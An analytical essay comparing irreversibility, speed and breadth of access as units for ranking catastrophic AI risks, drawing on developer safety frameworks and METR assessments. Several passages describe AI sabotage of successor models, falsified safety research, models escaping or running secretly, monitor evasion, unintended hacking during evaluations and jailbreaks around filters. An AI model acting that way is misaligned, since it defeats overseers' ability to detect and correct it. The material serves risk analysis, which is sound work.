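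This assumes that the company learns for certain whether the model is harmful by waiting. Suppose instead that it spends the wait on a safety test that never rejects a harmless model but misses some harmful ones. The test would have to catch more than five in six harmful models for waiting to be better than an immediate irreversible release. Developers also learn a lot by watching people use a model, and private testing can't fully replace that. If only public use would reveal the harm, the company would learn nothing about it by keeping the model private.

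A developer that plans to publish weights can avoid much of this problem by first offering the model through its own servers, where it can learn from real use and still withdraw the model. Researchers who need the weights have to wait, but the example suggests that the delay can be well worthwhile.

### Is every choice irreversible?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that every choice is irreversible in some sense, because time runs in only one direction. Someone who spends an afternoon playing tennis never gets that afternoon back. Missing out on a benefit can be irreversible too. If a company holds back a model that would have sped up the search for a medicine, some patients may die before the medicine arrives. A rule against all irreversible losses would therefore forbid both releasing the model and waiting.

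The example already includes the permanent loss from waiting, which is the first period's gain of 10. But waiting leaves the company free to release the model later, while publishing the weights removes a choice the company may badly want once it knows more. Sunstein accepted this reasoning and thought it could be worth giving something up to keep options open.

But waiting can also remove choices, so an analysis has to count the options lost by waiting as well as those lost by releasing. Suppose a less careful rival wins over the company's customers during the delay, and a harmless model would then bring less than 10 in the second period. If the gain fell below 7.5, waiting would be worth less than 6, and even an irreversible release would be better. Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally has this form, because a company that falls behind may not be able to regain its influence.

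Sunstein's point most weakens the case for judging irreversibility by what happens to the victim. Every death is permanent, whether from a pandemic or a fall, so this test can't rank one lethal capability above another. It can only separate deaths and lasting injuries from harms such as stolen money, which an insurer can replace.

### Permanence and existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made permanence part of his definition of existential risk. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable development.

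An existential catastrophe is irreversible for society on the largest possible scale, and its definition doesn't depend on the number of deaths. A worldwide dictatorship that killed few people could be one if it never ended, while a war that killed 7 billion people would not be one if the survivors eventually rebuilt a flourishing civilization. The loss of democracy in a single country normally would not be one either, since other countries would remain free and might help to restore it.

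Nobody can observe permanence in advance, so anyone who uses it as a unit has to estimate the chance of recovery. Suppose one disaster would kill 5 billion people and has a 1% chance of preventing recovery forever, while another would kill nobody but has a 5% chance of locking in a terrible world government. If either permanent outcome would destroy the same amount of human potential, the second disaster is five times as bad when measured by permanence, but causes no harm when measured by deaths. Both percentages would be guesses, and laboratory trials could not improve them much.

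### OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable"

OpenAI uses five criteria to choose which capabilities to track, and one of them includes a form of reversibility. An outcome must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that once it has happened, its severe harms are either felt immediately or inevitable because there is no feasible remedy. OpenAI says a framework from Meta helped inform this criterion.

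A harm meets the test if it arrives quickly or if people cannot remedy it. A cyberattack that shuts down hospitals can meet it because people feel the effects at once, even if technicians later restore every computer. A pathogen that takes months to spread can meet it if nobody has a way to stop the deaths. A harm fails the test only if it arrives slowly and people could still remedy it, as with some harms that build up over years.

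Under both conditions, by the time anyone sees the problem, it is too late to prevent the damage. Read closely, "irremediable" refers to harm that has yet to arrive. For example, a pathogen has escaped and most of its victims are still healthy, but nobody can protect them. A company therefore can't plan to release a model first and respond later. That is a sensible reason to prepare safeguards in advance, and it is close to Arrow and Fisher's reason for caution.

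"Irremediable" differs from "irreversible", although The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* used "irreversible" to describe the criterion. Nobody can reverse a leak of credit card numbers, but banks can remedy most of the harm by canceling the cards. Similarly, nobody can undo a virus's escape, but a vaccine might still prevent most of the deaths.

Whether a harm can be remedied therefore depends on the world's defenses. The United States stores enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, while a newly designed virus would have no vaccine at first. OpenAI similarly warns that its Critical level for biology could involve millions of deaths with "few available societal safeguards". One of its planned responses is to contribute to pandemic preparedness. If that work succeeded, the same capability would be less dangerous by this unit, even though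 the model had not changed.

OpenAI relies on the idea most openly for AI self-improvement, which it tracks partly because a rapid acceleration of AI progress that is hard to follow is a "potentially irremediable" risk. The word "potentially" loosens the criterion, which requires harm to be inevitable because there is no remedy. Nobody knows whether people could slow such an acceleration once it had started, so OpenAI is right to apply the criterion loosely here, but it could do the same for other uncertain risks.

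OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, saying that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, but it did not specify which ones they failed. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the need for a wider response doesn't remove the developer's own responsibility.

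Another problem with relying on society to repair political manipulation is that a successful campaign against democracy would damage the elections, courts and free press needed for the repair. A lost democracy could therefore be irremediable in OpenAI's sense. It probably still would not count as severe harm, because OpenAI defines that by deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, and a country can lose its democracy without much of any of them.

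### Anthropic's sabotage threshold

One of Anthropic's thresholds instead applies irreversibility to the odds of a catastrophe. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". For example, a model that helps to train its successor might plant a hidden flaw in it, or falsify the research that the company uses to judge whether the successor is safe.

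The irreversible harm here is a rise in the probability of a global catastrophe, so a model can cross the threshold even if nobody dies and the catastrophe never happens. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gives the example of an increase of 50% or more in that probability. It treats a 50% increase as about half as bad, in expected harm, as the original risk.

Like an uplift ratio, the percentage means little without the baseline. A 50% increase in the chance of the catastrophe adds 100 times as many expected deaths if the original chance was 2% as if it was 0.02%.

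Whether sabotage raises the odds "irreversibly" depends largely on whether the company detects it. If the company finds the hidden flaw, it can usually retrain the successor, and the odds fall again. Suppose the sabotage would add one percentage point of risk spread evenly over ten years, but the company has a 10% chance each month of finding and fixing the flaw. The flaw would last about ten months on average, so the added risk would be about a twelfth of a percentage point. Anthropic makes the same connection in its policy, noting that irreversible sabotage "would generally mean unnoticed" sabotage.

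Monitoring can therefore turn an irreversible risk into a reversible one. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds about 20% to the computing required. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

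If a model copies its own weights to computers outside the company, the company may notice immediately and still be unable to undo it. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, describes how Anthropic separates reversible threats from irreversible ones. For most reversible threats, Anthropic argues that a misbehaving model would probably try several times, that monitors would catch at least one attempt, and that staff could then limit the harm. For irreversible threats, it focuses on models that escape or keep running secretly inside the company, and argues that it would probably stop them before they caused a catastrophe.

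Reversible and irreversible harms need separate arguments. If monitors catch half of all attempts, they have a 99.9% chance of catching at least one out of ten. That is reassuring if staff can then repair the damage from the others. But if a single success does permanent harm, the same monitors have a 50% chance of failing to prevent it on the first attempt.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that Anthropic can reliably stop future models from escaping. He also doubts that it would notice every problem. Models in one of its evaluations had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and three incidents involved hacking real websites, but Anthropic found this only in a large review after the events at OpenAI. The episode is evidence against assuming that staff will notice whatever goes wrong, though it doesn't show that a model could hide deliberate sabotage. Anthropic rated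 the risk from sabotage as "very low but not negligible" in February and raised its rating for misaligned models to "low" in August, citing greater uncertainty.

### Which capabilities rise and which fall

If risks were ranked primarily by how irreversible their harm to society is, sabotage of AI development and uncontrolled self-improvement would move to the top, although neither has to kill anyone at first. New contagious pathogens would stay near the top because they could spread too far to contain. Large-scale political manipulation, which is outside OpenAI's framework, would rank near them, at least if it could make a government impossible to remove.

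A threshold that counted only harm society cannot reverse would exclude most cyberattacks and fraud. It would also exclude chemical weapons, since a city can recover from an attack that permanently harms its victims. Anthropic's risk reports already leave cyberattacks out of their main threat models. Mowshowitz calls this odd, though he understands the argument that such attacks are not catastrophic enough by themselves. His concern is reasonable, because a long series of repairable attacks can still do enormous damage.

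Some cyberattacks would rank as more serious by reversibility than by money lost. If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer can no longer withdraw the model, much as if it had published the weights. The financial loss might look like that of ordinary industrial espionage, but the theft could rank above an attack that closed a bank for a week because it is harder to undo.

Taken strictly, though, the ranking would absurdly put the permanent loss of one minor historical archive above a recession that cost millions of people their jobs for five years. A better approach would measure both how large a loss is and how long it lasts, so that a permanent loss counts for more but doesn't automatically rank first.

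That approach needs a discount rate, the percentage by which a loss counts for less with each year of delay. At a discount rate of 3%, damage that costs $10 million a year forever is equivalent to a single loss of about $333 million, so a cyberattack that costs $400 million once is worse. At 1%, the permanent damage is equivalent to a single loss of $1 billion, which is worse than the cyberattack.

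## Speed as the unit

Whether people can stop a loss before it becomes large or permanent depends on speed. In discussions of AI risk, "speed" covers three quantities. The harm rate is the number of people an event hurts per hour or day. The response time is how long defenders take to notice the event and stop it. Capability growth is how fast AI models improve, which affects how long people have to prepare.

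### Harm rate and response time

If harm arrives at a steady rate, then:

total harm = harm rate × response time

Suppose a chemical release injures 100 people an hour until emergency crews stop it after 10 hours, for a total of 1,000. A chatbot with a dangerous fault injures only 5 people a day, but nobody notices for two years, so it injures 3,650. The release injures people 480 times as fast but injures little more than a quarter as many. A company would rank the release first whether it compared the rates of harm or how soon most of the harm was done. If someone had found and fixed the chatbot's fault after 200 days, it would have injured 1,000 people, as many as the release.

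Delay matters more when harm spreads. Suppose an outbreak starts with 10 cases and the total doubles every three days. After 30 days it has doubled ten times, to 10,240. If health officials contain it six days earlier, the total is 2,560, or three quarters less. If the harm grew by the same amount each day instead, acting six days earlier would prevent only a fifth of it. For anything contagious, including a computer worm, the useful figure is how many times the harm doubles before anyone can stop it.

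Some events happen too fast for people to respond. In January 2003, the number of computers infected by the Slammer worm initially doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The defenses that worked were already in place, such as a patch Microsoft had released six months earlier.

A company can't measure response time by testing its model, because response time depends on the defenders. The company has to estimate how quickly hospitals, banks or governments would react. Google does this roughly when it treats the "lower velocity" of manipulation as a reason against costly security measures.

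### Can a slow harm be a catastrophe?

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) that most discussion of AI catastrophe concerns "decisive" risks, in which one event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, ends or permanently cripples humanity. She contrasted these with "accumulative" risks, in which many smaller disruptions, including manipulation, insecure computer systems, mass surveillance and economic upheaval, make one another worse and weaken society over years. Eventually a shock that people could once have survived causes a collapse.

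A simple model shows why the usual units of harm miss gradual erosion. Suppose a society can absorb shocks of up to size 100, and small AI harms reduce that capacity by 5% a year. After ten years, its capacity is just under 60, so a shock of size 60, which it would have survived at the start, now brings it down. Anyone who counted harm by incident would blame that final shock and record little of the ten years of erosion.

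Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a different route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI systems take over those roles, institutions will need people less, and people will lose much of the leverage they get from being able to withhold cooperation. A state that collects most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, has less reason to worry about what its citizens want. Changes in one area can also drive changes in another, since companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying for rules that favor more replacement. All of this can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues thought the process could permanently leave humanity unable to influence its own future.

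One argument for using speed is that slow harms leave time to correct course. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. In 1987, governments agreed to phase the chemicals out, and the ozone layer is recovering. Reaching that agreement took thirteen years of research and negotiation, which would have been too slow to prevent damage done in a month.

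People don't always use the time that a slow harm gives them to respond. Doctors warned publicly about leaded gasoline in 1925. The United States did not finish banning it for cars until 1996, and the last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021. The harm was slow enough to stop at almost any point in those decades, but manufacturers disputed the evidence and each year's damage was hard to see.

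Gradual disempowerment would be even harder to correct, because voters who notice the problem after 20 years may have less power to fix it than they had at the start. The reply therefore holds only if people notice a slow harm while they can still act on it, which is a reason to start measuring slow harms early.

Both arguments for slow catastrophe are mostly theoretical, and neither includes a tested estimate of how likely the outcome is. Governments could at least track some of the relevant trends, such as workers' share of national income.

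### Thresholds for AI that does AI research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have at least one threshold for models that automate or speed up the development of AI, and none of these thresholds mentions victims.

| Threshold | What a model or company must reach | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | An effect like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 |
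| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a new generation of model in one fifth of the time, sustained for several months | Progress in 2024 |
| Anthropic | Full substitution for all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or a doubled rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation | For the doubling, both the expected rate and the fastest extended rate without significant AI help |
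| Google, acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has substantially accelerated AI progress | Historical rates |
| Google, automation level 1 | Full automation of any Google team that works on improving AI capabilities | The team's approximate cost |

Anthropic defines a doubling in the rate of progress as making two normal years' progress in one year. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain, so a doubled rate means gaining 81-fold in a single year, rather than 18-fold.

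Achieving this takes far more than doubling researchers' productivity. If computing power still grows threefold in the year, algorithms have to improve 27-fold to make up the rest, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labor.

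Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used similar reasoning to estimate that labor would have to speed up roughly four to nine times to double overall progress at first. Sustaining that pace would take a larger speedup, because researchers would use up the easy ideas sooner. Her rough estimate is that Anthropic's researchers now work ten times faster, as if each lived ten days for every day that passes outside, which is more useful than having ten times as many colleagues. The estimate is very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

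The same model shows how far apart OpenAI's two levels are. If the assistants at the High level doubled the company's research labor, algorithmic progress would be about 1.4 times as fast, and overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. The Critical level requires progress to be five times as fast. In OpenAI's example, an advance like the one from its o1 model to o3 would have to take about four weeks.

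The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that this test comes too late. At five times the 2024 pace, a company would make two and a half years of progress in six months before it had to conclude that the acceleration was sustained. A company that progressed steadily at three times its old pace would cross Anthropic's threshold but never OpenAI's speed threshold. The essay also points out that OpenAI defines neither a generation of improvement nor "several months", so two people could look at the same releases and disagree about whether the company had crossed the line.

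OpenAI can partly defend its test. Waiting several months prevents one unusually good release from setting off a false alarm. The other half of the test, a superhuman research agent, is meant to give earlier warning, but that depends on recognizing a superhuman researcher, which is no easier to define.

The essay proposes a halt when a model's time horizon passes two months. The time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A fixed number would be easier for outsiders to check, provided someone can still measure it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also concluded that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Testing a two-month horizon requires finding tasks that take an expert about two months and recruiting experts to do them.

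Google doesn't give a number for its acceleration level. A model reaches the level only after people have used it to speed up AI development, so Google can use the level to confirm an acceleration but not to predict one. Google may rely on records of its own progress as well as on tests. For biological weapons, it has to allow for attackers who try harder than its testers to get dangerous help from a model, but it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google itself to speed up AI research. The distinction is sensible, but most of the relevant records are inside the company.

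### When AI only offsets a slowdown

Anthropic revised its threshold in July 2026 to specify that it is not met if AI tools make research much faster than it would be without them but overall progress stays constant or slows.

Suppose AI capabilities normally advance by 10 units a year. A shortage of chips would cut that to 5, but AI tools double the pace and bring it back to 10. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without the tools, but no faster than in previous years. Under the revised wording, the company also compares the pace with previous years, so it has not crossed the threshold.

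Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which then speeds up development further. If other factors keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up, the trend may continue. Anthropic admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The revision makes sense if the aim is to measure how quickly new dangers are arriving, because a pace of 10 units a year leaves the same time to prepare, whatever its cause. But it can hide how much the result depends on what caused the slowdown. If the chip shortage ended and the tools still doubled the pace, progress would jump from 10 to 20 units a year. The company would then cross the threshold because chips became available, even though its AI tools were no more powerful than the year before. Reporting both comparisons would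 therefore be useful, even if only one determines whether the company has crossed the threshold.

### From a rate of progress to a number of deaths

The rate of progress can be a good warning sign because faster progress leaves less time to prepare for every other danger. Suppose 18 months normally pass between the first signs of a dangerous capability and the capability itself, and a company needs 12 months to build safeguards, so it has six months to spare. If the pace of progress doubles, the capability arrives after nine months and the safeguards are three months late. Anthropic says it concentrates on AI research because acceleration there could make all the other threats in its policy develop very quickly.

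AI might also speed up work on the safeguards. If the company could build them in six months instead of 12, it would still finish three months early. Filters and monitoring software might keep pace this way. Vaccine trials, legislation and international agreements probably would not, because trials have to wait for people's bodies to respond, legislation depends on elections, and agreements take patient negotiation.

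Another advantage is that a company can observe a rate before anyone is hurt, by comparing this year's models with last year's. It can't count the victims of a pandemic that hasn't happened.

The rate of AI progress alone doesn't show how dangerous the models are. If it had doubled in 2019, when language models struggled to keep a story coherent for a page, there would still have been years to prepare. The same doubling is more worrying when models are already close to several dangerous thresholds. A company that crosses a dangerous threshold slowly also needs safeguards as good as those of a company that crosses it quickly.

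Comparing a faster rate of AI research with a number of deaths requires further assumptions. Suppose faster research makes the hypothetical biological weapon from earlier, which adds 800 deaths a year, available two years sooner. If defenses arrive on the original date, the acceleration causes 1,600 extra deaths. If the defenses also arrive two years sooner, it causes none. If the acceleration also makes a medicine that saves 5,000 lives a year available two years sooner, it saves 8,400 more people than it kills, even if the defenses arrive on the original date. If it adds a 1% chance that people lose control of AI and everyone dies, that risk adds about 82 million expected deaths.

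The acceleration is the same in all four cases, but its effect ranges from thousands of lives saved to tens of millions lost. It may well be true that doubling the rate of AI progress is worse than a chemical weapon that kills 500 people, but that judgment depends on assumptions about defenses, benefits and control that aren't part of the rate. A threshold expressed as a rate works best as a trigger for preparation and closer investigation, with a separate estimate of harm used to decide how drastic the response should be.

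### Where current models stand

Anthropic has come closest to giving a public answer. In its February 2026 risk report, it argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but disagreed with the argument for it. Anthropic relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, partly because the sample was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also thought Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

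*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

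The following month, in its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated AI research as low and judged the model "well below" its human researchers and engineers. That comparison is mainly evidence about whether the model could replace them, and a model that falls far short of that can still make them much faster.

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

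The result depends a good deal on the method. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work. Outsiders can't check the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

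Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic had just written in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Yet when it released Mythos 5.2 on November 9, the company again decided that it had not done so. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the company's decisions on biology and misalignment but objected to this one.

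The measurements aren't precise enough to distinguish 1.9 from 2, so a strict reading is consistent with both views. The ratio also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's wording also requires a comparison with the fastest stretch covering at least three generations of models. If progress in that stretch had been 20% faster than in METR's baseline, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6.

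Other parts of the wording favor Cotra's reading. Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" a doubling, and it only has to be plausible that automation is a substantial cause. The threshold also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to greater acceleration, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year. For a threshold meant as a warning, the case for declaring it crossed seems stronger.

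If a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of any risk report that covers the model and has significant redactions. If Anthropic also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would have to delay development until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained.

Crossing the threshold would not by itself mean a disaster was likely. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

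METR assessed only Anthropic, so its assessment provides no direct evidence about OpenAI or Google. If OpenAI had accelerated by the same amount, it would be well short of its own fivefold test. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has nonetheless called for "extreme caution" over the potential for recursive self-improvement. Outsiders have had less opportunity to check where OpenAI stands. According to the essay on OpenAI's red line, self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card for which the company used no external evaluators.

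## Breadth of access as the unit

Breadth of access is the number of people who gain a dangerous ability because of a model. Faster AI progress can increase this number as well as make the ability available sooner. Breadth of access is easy to confuse with the number of people who use the model, the number an attack would hurt, or the number who want to carry one out.

Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot. A million of them know enough biology to make a weapon with its help, and 2,000 of those could have made one without it. About one of the million attempts an attack each year, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The chatbot's breadth is 998,000, the number of users who can make the weapon only with its help. This number doesn't depend on how many people attempt an attack or how many an attack kills.

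In the formula for added harm, breadth matters through the number of attempts:

attempts per year = people able to attack × share of them who try each year

A company can estimate the first factor from, for example, the number of biology graduates. The second depends on people's motives, which no test of a model can measure.

"Able" also needs a cutoff, because ability comes in degrees. Suppose a company counts anyone with at least a 1% chance of success as able. A model that raises a million people from 0.9% to 1.1% then has a breadth of a million, while one that raises 10,000 people from 2% to 30% has a breadth of zero. If all those people tried, the first model would add 2,000 successes and the second 2,800.

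### How the release changes breadth

Breadth depends on both what a model can do and how a company releases it. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, 2 million people have the training and equipment to turn a model's unfiltered advice into a weapon.

| Release | How many of them can get unfiltered advice | What could suddenly raise the number |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the company only | 100 | Someone steals and publishes the weights |
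| Vetted outsiders | 3,000 | An approved user shares a login |
| Public product with filters | 500 who find their own way around the filters | Someone publishes a way around the filters |
| Open weights | 2 million | Nothing, since everyone already has access |

A public product can give fewer people access to a dangerous capability than a vetted one, as long as its filters work. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organizations have to apply for Mythos, which is the same underlying model with looser safeguards. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it at first blocked almost all biology questions in Fable 5 so that it could offer the model to people in other fields.

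Access to a filtered product's dangerous capabilities can widen suddenly if someone publishes a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic was most concerned about jailbreaks that work across a whole subject and anyone can find with an internet search. It expected a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works for only a day would be of limited use to them. It had previously estimated that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available no more than about one day in every five to ten. By February it knew of none since May 2025, although it had taken longer than it hoped to fix those that testers found privately.

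This is reassuring, but a patient attacker could save up questions. Someone who needed 20 sessions and could get one every ten days would finish in about 200 days, which may add little delay to a project that takes months anyway.

Breadth of access also depends on whether vetting covers whole organizations or individuals. Since November 2025, Anthropic has exempted individual employees of large organizations from its filters, instead of whole organizations. At a company where 50 of 5,000 employees need the exemption, that cuts the number of people with unfiltered access by 99%.

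Even access inside a company's own operations can be broad. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the gap in filtering lasted 11 months. The 133 million are exchanges, not people. They would represent about 5,800 contractors if each had 100 exchanges per working day, or about 29,000 if each had 20. Most of them presumably had neither the training nor the wish to make a weapon, so the breadth was probably far smaller than either number.

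Open weights have the greatest breadth because the filters on a company's servers don't apply to copies run elsewhere. Anthropic noted in 2025 that a company that publishes a model's weights may be unable to pass tests of its safeguards, because users can probably remove the safeguards easily by retraining the model. Large models need expensive hardware, but people can rent it or use a copy that someone else runs.

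### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom argued that cheap, widely available destructive power is a distinct kind of danger. Building a nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and fairly easy for governments to control. Bostrom asked what would have happened if physics had instead allowed anyone to build one from common materials. Almost everyone would refuse to use such a bomb, but the few people willing to use it might destroy cities.

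Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" defines one type of vulnerability as a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who want mass destruction would be extremely likely to devastate civilization. Devastation here means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or about 1.2 billion people today. Bostrom assumes that governments can't reliably stop people in advance and that some people would do enormous harm even at great cost to themselves.

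If n people are able to attack and each has a probability w of trying in a given year, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one attempt = 1 − (1 − w)ⁿ

| People able to attack | Yearly chance if one in a million tries | Yearly chance if one in a billion tries |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.03% | 0.00003% |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.1% |
| 100 million | Almost 100% | 9.5% |

Once access is broad enough, reducing the number of people with bad intentions hardly helps. If 100 million people are able to attack and one in a million tries each year, persuading 90% of would-be attackers to give up still leaves about ten attempts a year.

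Breadth also affects which defenses can work. A government can watch 300 specialists or negotiate with the handful of states that have a weapon, but it can't negotiate with 100 million people, and watching them would mean monitoring almost everyone. Bostrom discussed constant surveillance as one possible response and acknowledged how badly a government could abuse it. Limiting who gets the ability is far less intrusive, so AI companies have good reason to consider breadth before a release.

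One objection is that very few people want to cause mass harm. Someone willing to kill a colleague or bomb a market may not want to start a pandemic that could kill their own family. But if one in a million of the world's 8.2 billion people had that intent, 8,200 people would try each year given the means, which seems like a lot.

There is little direct evidence of how often people who can kill many others choose to do so, because hardly anyone has had the means. Airline pilots offer a rough comparison, since each could kill more than a hundred people on almost any working day. Airlines employed roughly 250,000 pilots on average between 2005 and 2024, or 5 million pilot-years. Official investigators concluded that pilots deliberately crashed two airliners in that time, one in Namibia in 2013 and one in France in 2015, and they never settled the cause of some other crashes. Those two cases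 work out to about one per 2.5 million pilot-years.

The comparison is imperfect in both directions. Airlines screen their pilots, while nobody screens most of the people who could download a model. But a pilot can crash a plane in minutes, and someone making a weapon has to stay motivated for months. The motive might also be rarer when the victims number in the millions.

Another version of the objection is that people who want mass harm usually lack the skill. Before its sarin attack in Tokyo, Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin and apparently killed nobody, despite having money and trained scientists. Lack of skill is probably a large part of why such attacks have been so rare. But that offers little reassurance about AI, because a capable model might supply the skill.

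The danger therefore depends on how likely people with the ability are to try to use it, which nobody knows. If a million people had the ability and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of trying in a given year, there would be one attempt every thousand years on average. If the chance were one in a million, there would be an average of one attempt every year.

Bostrom's argument is weaker where wider access also helps defenders. For example, a software company that uses AI to find a flaw in its product can send the fix to all its customers. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic required safeguards on models that help novices with weapons because such models could greatly increase the number of people able to do this kind of damage, and because it saw no clear reason to expect defenses to improve enough to compensate.

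### Novices with known weapons, or experts with new ones?

Developers setting thresholds have to decide whether it is worse for many people to gain a less destructive ability or for a few to gain a more destructive one. OpenAI gives severity priority over breadth. It rates a model's capability High if the model could help novices create known threats, because terrorist attacks would become more likely and more frequent. It rates the capability Critical if the model could help experts create highly dangerous new threats, because spreading that ability could cause millions of deaths.

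OpenAI's Critical level also covers models that can engineer a biological threat on their own, not just those that help a small number of experts. Such a model might need no expert, so its breadth of access could be greater than that of a model at the High level.

Anthropic has a similar pair of thresholds, one for people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree and the other for well-funded teams that lack a world-leading specialist. A footnote gives "hundreds" as an example of the number of such specialists. For the second threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry use the same kinds of protection as for the first, but strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers. In February it considered the whole sequence of events leading to the use of a novel weapon "highly unlikely", but prioritized it because of the potential damage.

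A simple calculation supports this order. Suppose a model gives a million novices a 1% chance of making a weapon that kills 10,000 people, and gives 300 specialists a 30% chance of making one that kills 10 million. None of them could succeed without it, and one in a million in each group tries each year:

- Novices: 1,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 expected deaths a year
- Specialists: 300 × 0.000001 × 0.3 × 10,000,000 = 900 expected deaths a year

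The specialists are nine times as dangerous by this measure, although there are more than 3,000 novices for each specialist. But if novices were ten times as willing to attack, their total would rise to 1,000 and exceed the specialists'. Even at the original rate, a novice attack would succeed about once a century, while a specialist attack would succeed about once in 11,000 years. Someone who lived for 80 years would have about a 55% chance of seeing a successful novice attack and less than a 1% chance of seeing a successful specialist attack.

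Counting only the 300 specialists also misses part of what Anthropic's second threshold covers. If a model can replace a specialist, teams without one become able to attack. Suppose 30,000 biologists could lead such a team. If they were as willing and as likely to succeed as the specialists, they would cause 90,000 expected deaths a year. If only 1% of them could raise the money, the total would fall back to 900. If the funded teams also succeeded only 3% of the time, it would be 90, slightly below the novices' total.

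It isn't obvious that novices are more willing than experts to cause harm. Experts have careers to lose and colleagues who might notice something strange, but the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefense scientist sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activities the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, the company blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development. The scientists may not have wanted a weapon, since much legitimate research looks similar, but the case suggests a weakness of vetted access, which keeps out novices but may admit the people best able to use a model for a novel weapon.

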